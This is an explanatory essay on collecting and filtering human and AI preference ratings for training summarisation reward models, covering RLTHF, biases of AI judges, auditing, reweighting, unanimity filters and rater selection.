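Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to divide them. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, has six steps:

1. GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini reads a list of criteria for a good summary and picks the better summary in every comparison.
2. A reward model learns from those ratings.
3. The program calculates a margin for each comparison, r(x, AI's choice) − r(x, other summary), and sorts the comparisons from the highest margin to the lowest. A negative margin means that the reward model disagrees with a rating it was trained on.
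4. The program finds two sharp bends in the sorted curve. Above the upper bend (the "elbow") it trusts the AI's ratings. Below the lower one (the "knee") it expects many mistakes.
5. It reverses the lowest ratings of all without asking anyone. The cut-off is the elbow's margin with the sign changed, so an elbow at +3 means reversing everything below −3. People start rating at that cut-off.
6. A new reward model trains on the human ratings, each repeated four times, and on AI ratings from some way above the knee. The program then recalculates the margins and the cycle repeats.

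Xu and colleagues ran this method on a random quarter of the data, with people rating 4% of that quarter in each round. They then used the last reward model to rate the whole dataset, and trained a summariser on those ratings with DPO. Their main TL;DR result used human ratings for about 6,500 comparisons, which is 7% of the full dataset and 28% of the quarter.

### Why a reward model can contradict its own training data

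Suppose some comparisons pair an accurate summary with one that swaps two people's roles, and the AI rater picks the accurate one 79% of the time, with random errors. A reward model that fits all these ratings with one rule will score the accurate summaries higher by ln(0.79/0.21), or about 1.3. The correct ratings then have a margin of +1.3 and the wrong ones −1.3, so the wrong ones are at the bottom of the list.

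This works only if the reward model learns the general rule rather than memorising individual ratings. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes an image classifier trained with 40% of its labels changed at random. It first learned to predict the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled images, and later memorised the wrong labels. A reward model trained for too long would likewise give every mistaken rating a positive margin. Xu and colleagues trained theirs for two passes through the data.

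Random errors are easier to handle, though. According to *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), real errors tend to depend on the content of the example, but researchers have mostly tested methods for learning from bad labels on artificial noise.

If the AI rater always picks the longer of two summaries, even when the extra words are padding that people would mark down, the reward model learns to reward padding. Each of these mistakes then gets a positive margin, so the program does not send any of them to a person.

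Suppose the AI rater's bias is inconsistent, so that it picks the padded summary in 90 comparisons out of 100 and the better, shorter one in 10. A reward model trained on these ratings favours padding by ln(90/10), or 2.2, so the 10 correct ratings look wrong. If they fall below the automatic cut-off, the program reverses them and makes the data worse. If they go to people instead, the people confirm them, and each then counts four times. The next reward model is trained on the equivalent of 40 ratings for short summaries and 90 for padded ones, which cuts its preference for padding to 0.8. Some of the 90 mistaken ratings may then score low enough to be sent to people. Repeating the process can therefore reduce an inconsistent bias, but not a perfectly consistent one, because there are no correct ratings for people to confirm.

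### Results on the TL;DR comparisons

With GPT-4o's ratings alone, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.8%. RLTHF raised it to 88.0%, and a new reward model trained on the fully re-rated dataset reached 89.6%. Xu and colleagues calculate that targeted ratings improved accuracy 5.3 times as much per human rating as random ones, which implies that random correction gained less than 2 points. This is about what one would expect, because if 21% of the AI's ratings are wrong, checking a random 7% of them fixes only 1.5% of the dataset.

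The table shows how the choice of ratings affected the summariser, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Each figure is the share of about 4,000 test posts on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's summary to the starting model's.

| Ratings used for training | GPT-4o as AI rater | GPT-4o mini as AI rater |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI, with random human corrections | 59.8% | 57.5% |
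| RLTHF | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| All "human" | 60.2% | 60.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. RLTHF beats random correction by 2.5 points with GPT-4o, where there was little to gain because the AI's ratings were already almost as useful as the full human set. With the weaker rater, it wins by 4.9 points, which is more convincing.

It is unclear how much of that lead comes from finding mistakes. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's ratings, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 74.7% to 83.7%. Without the fourfold repetition and the cut-off above the knee, the same number of targeted human ratings raised it to 76.0%, barely above the 75.2% reached with no human ratings. The random baseline, which Xu and colleagues themselves call a "strawman approach", seems to have had neither feature. A fairer baseline would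 repeat the randomly chosen human ratings four times and discard the same share of doubtful AI ratings.

### Who the human rater was

Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers for this experiment from OpenAI's stored ratings and collected no new ones. They first trained a reward model on all the original ratings and reversed the 20% that conflicted with its predictions. They treated the resulting ratings as the truth in all their experiments.

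Reversing every rating that conflicts with a reward model's scores produces a dataset that matches those scores exactly. So RLTHF's corrections came, in effect, from a reward model trained on human ratings, and the paper's accuracy figures measure agreement with that model. Accuracy could approach 90% on data where two raters agree only 72% of the time because one reward model can learn to match another's scores far more closely than it can predict a person's choices.

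Xu and colleagues made the change because human mistakes tend to fall in the same part of the curve as the hard comparisons their method sends to people. They argue that raters with fewer comparisons to judge would make fewer mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives some support for trusting a model over a human label. It found that when language models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, over two thirds of those labels were human errors. But the person was right in up to a third of those cases, and many TL;DR disagreements come from near-ties, not errors.

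As a check, they trained one summariser on the original ratings and another on the altered ones. The win rates were 59.4% and 60.2%, too close to show that the reversals helped. The experiment also leaves out a difficulty of real projects, where people would be rating the comparisons on which they disagree most and RLTHF would count each of those noisy answers four times.

### Which mistakes AI judges of summaries make

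Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judge pairs of the summaries. One of the judges was GPT-4o mini, which Xu and colleagues had used as a rater.

Length strongly influenced which summary won. When the researchers didn't control length, the longer summary won 74% of the time, though in those wins it was only about 14 words longer on average. When they made all summaries of an article roughly equal in length, the longer one won 57% of the time.

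Some of that 74% is justified, because a longer summary can include more of what matters, but Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings to show how much. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, compares them with people. GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. When people called a pair a tie and an AI judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

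The order of the summaries mattered too. Zarei and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and forced it to choose. Between 24% and 53% of the verdicts changed when the summaries swapped places, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders on only 1%. These summaries were unusually alike, so order probably matters less in a typical TL;DR comparison.

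These two biases affect RLTHF differently. The reward model scores each summary separately, with no information about the order in which the AI rater saw them. If that order was random, the mistakes it caused look random too, and the margins should expose many of them. Length is visible in the summary itself, so the reward model can learn the AI rater's preference for it, and mistakes caused by that preference will end up among the trusted ratings.

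Mistakes caused by the order of the summaries are also easy to find without a reward model. A developer can have the AI rate each pair twice, once in each order, as Lee and colleagues did, and send a person the pairs on which its answer changes. Zarei and colleagues reduced order effects by letting the judges declare a tie and having them assess each summary in writing first. Together these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, although the tie option alone sometimes increased it.

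GPT-OSS-120b did not appear to favour its own summaries, a bias that developers often worry about. It was both a summariser and a judge, and it rated its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' average. Because only one model had both roles, the test could have missed a small effect.

Comparing several AI raters would catch some of the remaining mistakes. Agreement between the four judges was only fair to moderate (a kappa of 0.29 to 0.52), so a quirk of one would often show up as a disagreement, but a shared preference for length would not. In a study of grammar correction, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three AI judges' ratings matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 57.9% of the time when they split. Even the unanimous ratings were wrong on more than a fifth of the pairs.

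*Targeting Misalignment* proposes sending people the answers on which the reward model and the model in training conflict. In its experiments, the method improved results even with a biased reward model. But if a reward model gives padded summaries higher scores, a summariser trained against it for long enough will learn to pad, and padding will no longer cause the conflict that would send a summary to a person.

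### Auditing a random share

The obvious remedy is to have people rate a random sample of all the comparisons, including those where the AI rater and the reward model agree. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which deals with AI labels in social science, requires every item to have a known chance, greater than zero, of going to an expert. Choosing 100 documents out of 10,000 at random gives each a 1% chance. If some kinds of comparison are more likely to be chosen than others, researchers can use the known chances to correct for this statistically.

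RLTHF includes a check of this kind, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data (at most 93 of the TL;DR comparisons) and uses only the ratings with the highest margins. It could reveal that the AI had misunderstood the task, but it would probably miss a moderate bias towards length.

Noise in the human ratings makes an audit harder to read. By the simple model used earlier for OpenAI's raters, one person picks the better summary 83% of the time, so a single rater would disagree with a perfect AI on 17% of comparisons. If a share e of the AI's ratings is wrong, the expected disagreement is

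0.17 × (1 − e) + 0.83 × e = 0.17 + 0.66e

An AI that is wrong 10% of the time would therefore produce about 24% disagreement. With 400 audited comparisons, the standard error is about 2 points, which is small enough to tell 24% from 17%. To estimate the 17%, the developer first needs several people to rate some of the same comparisons. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a cheaper method in which ordinary annotators label the whole audit sample, experts settle only part of it, and a statistical correction extends the experts' judgements to the rest.

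At Lee and colleagues' prices, human ratings for all 92,858 TL;DR rows would cost about $62,000. RLTHF's 6,500 human ratings, plus AI ratings for a quarter of the dataset, would cost about $5,700. Auditing 400 comparisons would add less than $300, or about 33 hours of work at five minutes each. That is cheap for checking the overall error rate, but finding a rare fault costs more, because a problem that affects 2% of comparisons would appear only about eight times in 400.

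The auditors should not see the AI's answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels that an AI had filled in for tables of emissions data, and reviewers who viewed AI more favourably left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Hiding the answers doesn't help with mistakes that people and the AI share. If both treat copied sentences as a sign of accuracy, as OpenAI's raters did in 2019, the audit will miss the resulting mistakes.

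Once an audit finds a bias, the developer has to remove it from the ratings nobody checked. One option is to show the AI rater corrected examples. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) finds human-rated pairs similar to each new pair and puts them in the AI's instructions. On TL;DR, however, Lee and colleagues found that examples lowered PaLM 2 L's agreement with people, from 77.4% with none to 69.8% with eight. They used the same hand-picked examples for every comparison, so examples closely matched to each comparison might work better.

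Another option is to correct the training loss directly. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* does this for DPO:

corrected loss = AI loss on all comparisons − average of (AI loss − trusted loss) on the audited ones

The audited comparisons have both an AI rating and a trusted one, so the second term estimates how far the AI's bias has shifted the loss. The researchers tested this on TL;DR with an AI rater they had adjusted to favour longer summaries. This rater agreed with the trusted ratings only 63% of the time. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries, as judged by Claude 5.5 Haiku.

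| Share with trusted ratings | Trusted and AI ratings simply mixed | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

Using trusted ratings for every comparison gave 81.6%, so even a 30% share closed less than half of the gap. Haiku was the judge and had also supplied the trusted ratings, which favours any method that follows them closely. With GPT-6 Luna as judge, the correction added about 2 points at the larger shares and only 0.4 at 5%.

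A 5% share here is about 740 ratings. The correction is noisy at that size, and more AI ratings can't fix this. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that if a correction removes all of the AI's bias on average, the variance of each training step can't fall below a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human ratings, except in a special case. They propose accepting a little bias in exchange for less noise, by giving the human correction the weight

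a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI's bias and S is the noise in a human rating that the AI's rating can't account for. If B² is 1 and S is 100, the correction gets half its full weight with 100 human ratings and 90% with 900. A small audit of a good AI rater should therefore change the training only slightly, while a badly biased rater justifies a strong correction even from a few ratings. Frankel and colleagues estimate these quantities during training. Their largest tests used chatbot answers and mathematics problems, not summaries.

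## How selection can bias the reward model

An audit can find raters' bias, but selection can add bias even when every rating is careful and honest. Whether it does depends largely on if the selection rule uses the rating itself.

Some selection rules, such as uncertainty sampling, BAL-PM and ActiveDPO, use only the inputs available before anyone rates a comparison, which are the post, the two summaries and the ratings of earlier comparisons. Other rules use the comparison's own rating. Developers apply such a rule when they keep only confident or unanimous ratings, drop ratings that conflict with an outside reward model, or dismiss raters who disagree with researchers.

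Suppose 70% of people prefer summary A to summary B. A rule based on inputs may select this comparison often or never, but whenever it does, the rater still has a 70% chance of choosing A. If an outside reward model scores A higher and the developer drops every rating that conflicts with it, A wins all the remaining ratings.

### Selecting on inputs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show why selection on inputs is often harmless. They prove that, up to a constant factor, the usual reward-model loss equals

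loss = constant + average of KL(true probability ‖ predicted probability)

The KL term is zero when the predicted chance of each answer matches its true chance. The average is taken over the pairs in the data, so a pair that appears twice as often counts twice as much.

If the reward model can match every true probability, it can bring all the KL terms to zero together. The mix of pairs then doesn't change the ideal fit, although it still affects how many ratings the model needs to reach it. If the model can't match them all, some errors remain, and training shifts them onto the pairs that appear least often.

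For example, suppose raters prefer the longer of two summaries 80% of the time on complicated posts and 40% of the time on simple ones, and a crude reward model can learn only one length preference for all posts. If half the comparisons come from each kind of post, the model learns that longer summaries win 60% of the time. If a selection rule takes 80% of the comparisons from simple posts, that figure falls to 48%, and the model favours shorter summaries even on complicated posts.

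A large reward model reads the post, so it could learn both preferences. One of OpenAI's tests suggests that size helps. OpenAI took reference summaries from r/tifu, a forum for embarrassing stories, and added "What should I do?" to the end, which makes little sense when the writer isn't asking for advice. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the original summary 34.3% of the time, while the one with 6.7 billion preferred it 74.5%. Most of OpenAI's posts came from forums where people do ask for advice, and only about 7% came from r/tifu. The smaller model may have learned that a closing question makes a summary of any post better. OpenAI didn't test this explanation, which would have required training on a different mix of forums.

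### When raters want different things

An ordinary reward model gives each summary one score, whoever is judging it, so it can't represent a group of people with conflicting tastes. Making the model bigger doesn't help if the information it lacks is about the raters.

Suppose ten raters rank three summaries from best to worst. Four rank them A, B, C. Three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. No set of scores can fit all three results.

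*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained equally often on every pair ranks options by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Here summary A averages 55%, B 50% and C 45%, so A comes first. If a selection rule never picks the comparison of A with B, the model trains only on comparisons in which B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It then ranks them B, C, A, so A falls from first to last even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

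*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) proves more generally that whenever Bradley–Terry scores can't match people's true preferences, some other mix of comparisons gives different scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that there is no limit to how bad the result can be, using a chain of options in which nearly all comparisons are between neighbours. As the chain grows, the average value to people of the option with the highest reward approaches zero, while another option's average stays at a third. These are worst cases, and the distortion would be much milder if raters broadly agreed about what makes a good summary.

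Selecting comparisons by their inputs can also create an overall bias in the ratings of an AI rater that looks unbiased on average. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a rater's errors may balance out over the original mix of comparisons but not over the selected ones. Suppose an AI rater picks the longer summary 10 percentage points too often on long posts and 10 points too rarely on short ones. If half the posts are long and half are short, the errors cancel. If an active selection rule takes 80% of its comparisons from long posts, the AI rater picks the longer summary 6 points too often overall. Auditing the AI rater on the original mix would therefore not be enough to clear it for use with active selection.

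### Does it matter which models wrote the summaries?

The Bradley–Terry model could also be wrong in a way that depends on how a developer pairs summaries. Bakshi and colleagues had found that votes between versions of one chatbot were unusually decisive, and they looked for the same effect in the TL;DR comparisons. If the effect exists there, raters comparing two summaries by the same model would favour the higher-scoring one more often than the scores imply.

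They used both the training and validation data, a total of 177,467 comparisons of summaries from 81 sources. Their formula adds a multiplier k to the usual one:

P(A over B) = σ(k × (quality of A − quality of B))

They set k to 1 for comparisons between a human summary and a model's, and estimated k for other kinds of pair. They also let summaries from the same source differ in quality, so that a source with very uneven output wouldn't be mistaken for one with decisive comparisons.

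| Pair of summaries | Multiplier k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the same model | 1.17 | 1.08 to 1.24 |
| Two versions of a model | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.12 |
| Two sizes of a model | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Models from two families | 1.04 | 0.97 to 1.14 |

The researchers call the test inconclusive. The first row resembles the chatbot effect, but the evidence is weak. For samples from the same model, k was 1.02 in the training split alone and 1.08 in the validation splits, and both intervals include 1. Among summaries by models, choices were less decisive the more similar the two summaries were in meaning, the opposite of what the researchers had found with chatbots. When they repeated the calculation with more simulation draws, k for models from two families rose to 1.15, almost the same as the 1.16 for samples from the same model.

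Even if k is truly 1.17, the effect is modest, turning a predicted 60% preference into about 62%. The information in a rating grows with k², so each rating would carry about 37% more information than the scores suggest, compared with 4% more if k is 1.02. A reward model trained only on pairs of summaries from the same model would learn gaps about 17% too wide. This effect is too small and too uncertain to be a reason for or against using such pairs. It probably matters much more whether the comparisons cover the kind of summaries that training will produce.

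### Correcting the mix with weights

A developer who knows how selection changed the mix can correct for this by weighting each rating by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. If hard pairs are 20% of the population but 60% of the sample, each rating of a hard pair gets a weight of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. The other pairs are 80% of the population and 40% of the sample, so their ratings each get a weight of 2.

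The price is noisier estimates, because a minority of the ratings now does most of the work. A standard formula gives the number of unweighted ratings that would be equally precise, assuming all ratings are about equally noisy:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 10,000 ratings in this example, the effective number is 6,000. The hard pairs the developer deliberately collected now carry only a fifth of the total weight.

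Active selection makes the weights harder to calculate, because the chance of picking each comparison changes at every step. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth derive weights that make the average loss on the selected examples match the average over the whole pool, for any fixed model:

weight = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of examples selected, and q is the chance of picking this example at step m. Random selection gives every example a weight of 1. When a rule selects 4,096 of the 92,858 TL;DR comparisons, the first example picked gets a weight of 0.14 if it was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection, and 1.96 if it was half as likely.

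The method works only if every comparison has some chance of being selected. A rule that always selects the highest-scoring comparisons breaks this condition, but a developer can fix the rule by selecting at random some of the time, or by drawing comparisons with probabilities that rise with their scores.

The chances of selection must not be too small, either. Gleave and Irving's program kept the top-ranked of 16 random comparisons, so a comparison in the middle of the ranking was about 2,000 times less likely to be picked than under random selection. If it were picked, it would need a weight of about 2,000, and that one rating could outweigh the rest.

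Correcting the bias doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues found that their weights improved simple models such as linear regression, but often did nothing for neural networks or made them worse. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) summarises their explanation. A flexible model overfits, so its training loss is too low. Active selection favours difficult examples, which raises the loss. The two errors partly cancel, so removing only one can increase the total error. Since reward models are large neural networks, weighting may be more useful for measuring their accuracy on a selected sample than for training them.

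No weighting of this kind can undo a filter that removes every rating for one of the summaries, because nothing is left to weight.

### What keeping only unanimous comparisons does

Unanimity is a common filter, and its effect is easy to work out. Suppose k raters judge a comparison independently and each prefers A with probability p. All of them choose A with probability pᵏ and all choose B with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Among the comparisons that survive, the odds in favour of A are therefore

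kept odds = [p / (1 − p)]ᵏ

With p = 0.7 and three raters, all three choose A 34.3% of the time and all three choose B 2.7% of the time. The filter discards the other 63% of comparisons. A wins 92.7% of those that remain (0.343/0.370), although each rater has only a 70% chance of choosing it.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so raising the odds to the power k multiplies the gap by k. Here it grows from 0.85 to 2.54. A reward model that fits the unanimous data perfectly learns k × r where the true reward is r. Putting this into the formula for the ideal summariser gives

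π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(k × r(x, y) / β) / Z(x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / (β/k)) / Z(x)

Keeping only comparisons on which three raters agree therefore has the same effect as cutting the KL coefficient β to a third, so OpenAI's β of 0.05 would act like 0.017. In OpenAI's runs, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 had already raised the summariser's divergence from 3.8 to 19. A developer could over-optimise a summariser this way without any change in the reward model's accuracy, because tripling every reward gap leaves the ranking unchanged.

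This also complicates tests of filters. If a developer trains one summariser with unanimous ratings and another with all ratings, using the same β for both, the first gets much stronger optimisation, which alone could cause a difference in quality. A fair test would triple β for the unanimous data, or scale both sets of rewards to the same spread, as OpenAI's 2019 team did.

The derivation assumes that every comparison has the same number of raters. In the TL;DR data, some comparisons have one rating and others have 22. A single rating is always unanimous, so the filter never removes it. If 80% of people prefer A to B and one person has rated the pair, the gap stays at 1.39. If 60% prefer C to D and five people have rated that pair, the filter inflates the gap from 0.41 to 2.03. The weaker preference then has the larger gap, and changing β cannot correct this.

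The calculation also assumes that raters decide independently. Suppose 90% of raters at one firm prefer A but only 50% at another, and all three ratings of a comparison come from the same firm, chosen at random. The overall preference for A is still 70%, but among unanimous comparisons it rises to 87%, rather than the 92.7% expected with independent raters. If all three raters always agree, the filter removes nothing and the preference stays at 70%.

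Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree also changes the mix of inputs. With three independent raters, this filter keeps 25% of evenly matched pairs, but 73% of pairs in which each rater has a 90% chance of preferring one particular summary. Close comparisons therefore make up a smaller share of the data.

Taking the majority choice exaggerates preferences less. With three raters, a 70% preference becomes 78.4%, and the reward gap grows by about half. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) study this effect in *How many labelers do you have?*, using a simplified model where all labellers judge by the same standard. They prove that training on majority votes inflates the scale of the learned scores roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of labellers. Training on every vote recovers the correct scale and needs less data to get the ranking right, provided the assumed link between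 scores and votes is correct. Majority votes are more robust when that link is wrong.

In tests on real data, Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on majority votes gave less reliable probabilities and made more classification errors than models trained on every individual rating. A developer who has already paid for several ratings of a comparison should therefore usually train on all of them.

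Filtering by confidence is harder to correct because its effect depends on why people feel confident. For example, raters might split evenly between a long summary and a short one, but 60% of those who choose the long one might be confident, compared with 40% of those who choose the short one. Keeping only the confident ratings would then turn an even split into a 60% preference for the long summary.

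### Whose judgement survives

Researchers who dismiss raters for disagreeing with them are selecting data by its ratings, a whole person at a time. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI openly defined the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because the researchers couldn't do all the comparisons themselves.

OpenAI had good reason to be strict with raters after those in 2019 favoured copied text. But a rater with a low agreement rate may be careless or may have different priorities. One comparison OpenAI published shows how reasonable people can differ. The text being summarised is about a woman who grew up without her mother and is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose a summary that covers more of her situation but wrongly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. Three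 chose one that is accurate but misses the main point.

Suppose that in 30% of a trial's comparisons, one summary covers more and the other is more accurate, and the researchers prefer coverage. A careful rater who shares that preference might agree with them on 80% of all comparisons. An equally careful rater who puts accuracy first might agree on 80% of the other comparisons but only 20% of these, or 62% overall. A 70% cut-off would exclude the second rater, and with them the view that accuracy matters more than coverage. Showing raters some comparisons twice would help distinguish careless raters from careful ones who disagree with the researchers, since careless raters are more likely to contradict themselves.

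OpenAI also invited its raters to take an anonymous survey, and 21 did. Thirteen were women and eight were men. Nine were in their twenties, two were in their fifties and none was 60 or older. About 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and roughly 85% had at least an undergraduate degree.

The survey was voluntary and covered only 21 raters. Even if a tenth of OpenAI's raters had been over 60, a random group of that size would include none of them about 11% of the time. The survey also has no figures for people who failed the trial or lost their jobs, so we can't tell whether screening by agreement changed the make-up of the group.

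Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, argue that the make-up of the raters matters because people of different backgrounds find different things relevant. From OpenAI's survey, they infer that the summaries will under-represent information of interest to older people and to people of nonbinary gender. They didn't test this prediction on any summaries. It is at least plausible for posts about relationships, where a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old may well disagree about which details matter.

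Stiennon and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that where people might disagree about the right behaviour, researchers' choices are probably not a suitable standard, and developers should hire raters from the affected groups. But they consider summarising fairly straightforward. Hagendorff and Fabi disagree, because automatic summaries could come to strongly influence how people see the world.

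Their practical advice conflicts with this, though. They recommend a small number of well-chosen raters with strong language skills, and would discard the data of anyone who deviates too far from a group of experts. New raters would have to judge at least ten practice summaries adequately, with about one point of leeway on a six-point scale. This replaces the researchers' judgement with the experts', and would exclude dissenting raters just as effectively.

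Some of their other suggestions avoid the problem. Monitoring response times can catch people who don't read the posts, whatever their opinions. Asking raters to check that a summary gives each group a fair share of space might reduce bias without replacing anyone. A developer could also screen raters with questions that have a clear answer, such as spotting a summary that swaps two people's roles, and leave out questions about what a summary should prioritise.

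### Choosing reward models on confident ratings

OpenAI also used selection when measuring its reward models. It chose among versions of each model using only the validation ratings that raters were confident in, which makes the test less noisy but favours reward models that are good at clear cases.

One version of the reward model might be right on 85% of clear comparisons and 55% of close ones, and another on 82% and 60%. The first scores higher on a test of clear comparisons, but the second scores higher on an equal mix, by 71% to 70%. The second may also work better for reinforcement learning, because pairs of summaries from a trained summariser tend to be close.

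OpenAI's larger reward model was less accurate on such pairs, matching raters' choices 62.3% of the time on samples from the RLHF-trained summariser, compared with 69.7% on samples from the starting model of the same size. But raters' agreement with one another fell more, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so noise in the ratings probably explains much of the model's drop. OpenAI didn't report which versions it would have chosen using all the validation ratings, so it is unclear whether the filter changed any decision.

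### The preference for longer summaries

In another test, OpenAI had people make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checked whether its reward models scored the edited versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The appendix gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%. When the edit lengthened the summary, the rates were nearly equal, at 89.2% for the model and 88.6% for people. Only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so the gap mostly disappears in an average over all edits.

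The reward model also seems to rely on length more than raters do in ordinary comparisons. On pairs of samples from the larger starting model, raters chose the longer summary 56.9% of the time and the reward model chose it 60.3% of the time. On samples from the RLHF-trained summariser, the figures were 55.8% and 59.8%, though with more noise.

No experiment has shown that selection caused the reward model's bias towards longer summaries. Raters somewhat prefer longer summaries, and a model trained on their choices could exaggerate that preference even if OpenAI's data selection played no part. Selection could have contributed, for example if the comparisons included too few good short summaries, or if the filtered validation data favoured versions of the reward model that relied on length. To find out, a researcher could train reward models on differently selected comparisons and test them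 on the shortening edits.

A developer can try to reduce the bias when collecting ratings. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest making brevity a separate criterion or asking raters how good a summary is for its length. Either would change the question raters answer, so the new ratings would not be directly comparable with OpenAI's.
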